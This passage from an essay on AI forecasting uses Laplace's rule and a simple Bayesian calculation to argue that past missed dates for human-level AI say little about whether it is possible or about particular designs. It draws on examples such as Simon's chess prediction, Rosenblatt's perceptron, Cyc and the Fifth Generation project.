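Applying Laplace's rule of succession to the 15 failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's data gives the next forecast a $\frac{1}{17}$ chance of being right, or about 6 per cent. But the rule assumes independent attempts, and these forecasts were closely related. Good, Simon and Minsky were all wrong for the same reason, that nobody had built a human-level AI by the 1990s. If the 15 forecasts amount to only three independent attempts, the chance rises to 20 per cent. Nobody knows how many independent attempts to count, so the record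 justifies caution about a new date but not a precise estimate.

One should also expect a run of failed forecasts before any success that takes a long time. Suppose someone had repeated Simon's chess forecast every year from 1957, always allowing ten years. By the end of 1987, 21 forecasts would have expired, all of them wrong. The 1987 forecast would have come true. A critic who relied only on the record would have rejected it with great confidence, while someone who looked at how fast chess programs were improving could have done better.

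For the same reason, repeated failure cannot prove that human-level AI is impossible. If it is impossible, every forecast will fail, but if it is possible and hard, the early forecasts will fail as well. Suppose that in 1956 you had given it a 10 per cent chance of being impossible, and otherwise thought it equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 200 years. After 70 years without success, the chance that it is impossible becomes

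$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times\frac{130}{200}}\approx 0.15.$$

So seven decades of failure would raise your doubt only from 10 to 15 per cent, even if nothing built by 2026 counts as human-level. The same calculation gives 47 per cent for someone who had expected success within 80 years, so the failures count mainly against people who were sure it would be quick.

A missed date is even weaker evidence against a particular design, because the date also depends on assumptions about money, computers and how many people will work on it. Shannon's plan for chess was sound, even though Simon's date was wrong by 30 years. Neural networks are a clearer example. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. No such machines appeared. In 1969 Minsky and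 Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind had serious limits, and funding for neural networks then nearly stopped. Today's strongest AI systems are much larger and deeper neural networks. The critics were right about the perceptron, but it would have been a mistake to reject all neural networks because the Navy's forecast failed.

A missed date is stronger evidence against a design when the designers got the resources they asked for. The Fifth Generation project had its ten years and its money, and Cyc had far more time and labour than Lenat first estimated, so a lack of resources doesn't easily explain why either missed its date. Webmind ran out of money more than a year before its planned completion date, so its missed date is much weaker evidence against Goertzel's design.
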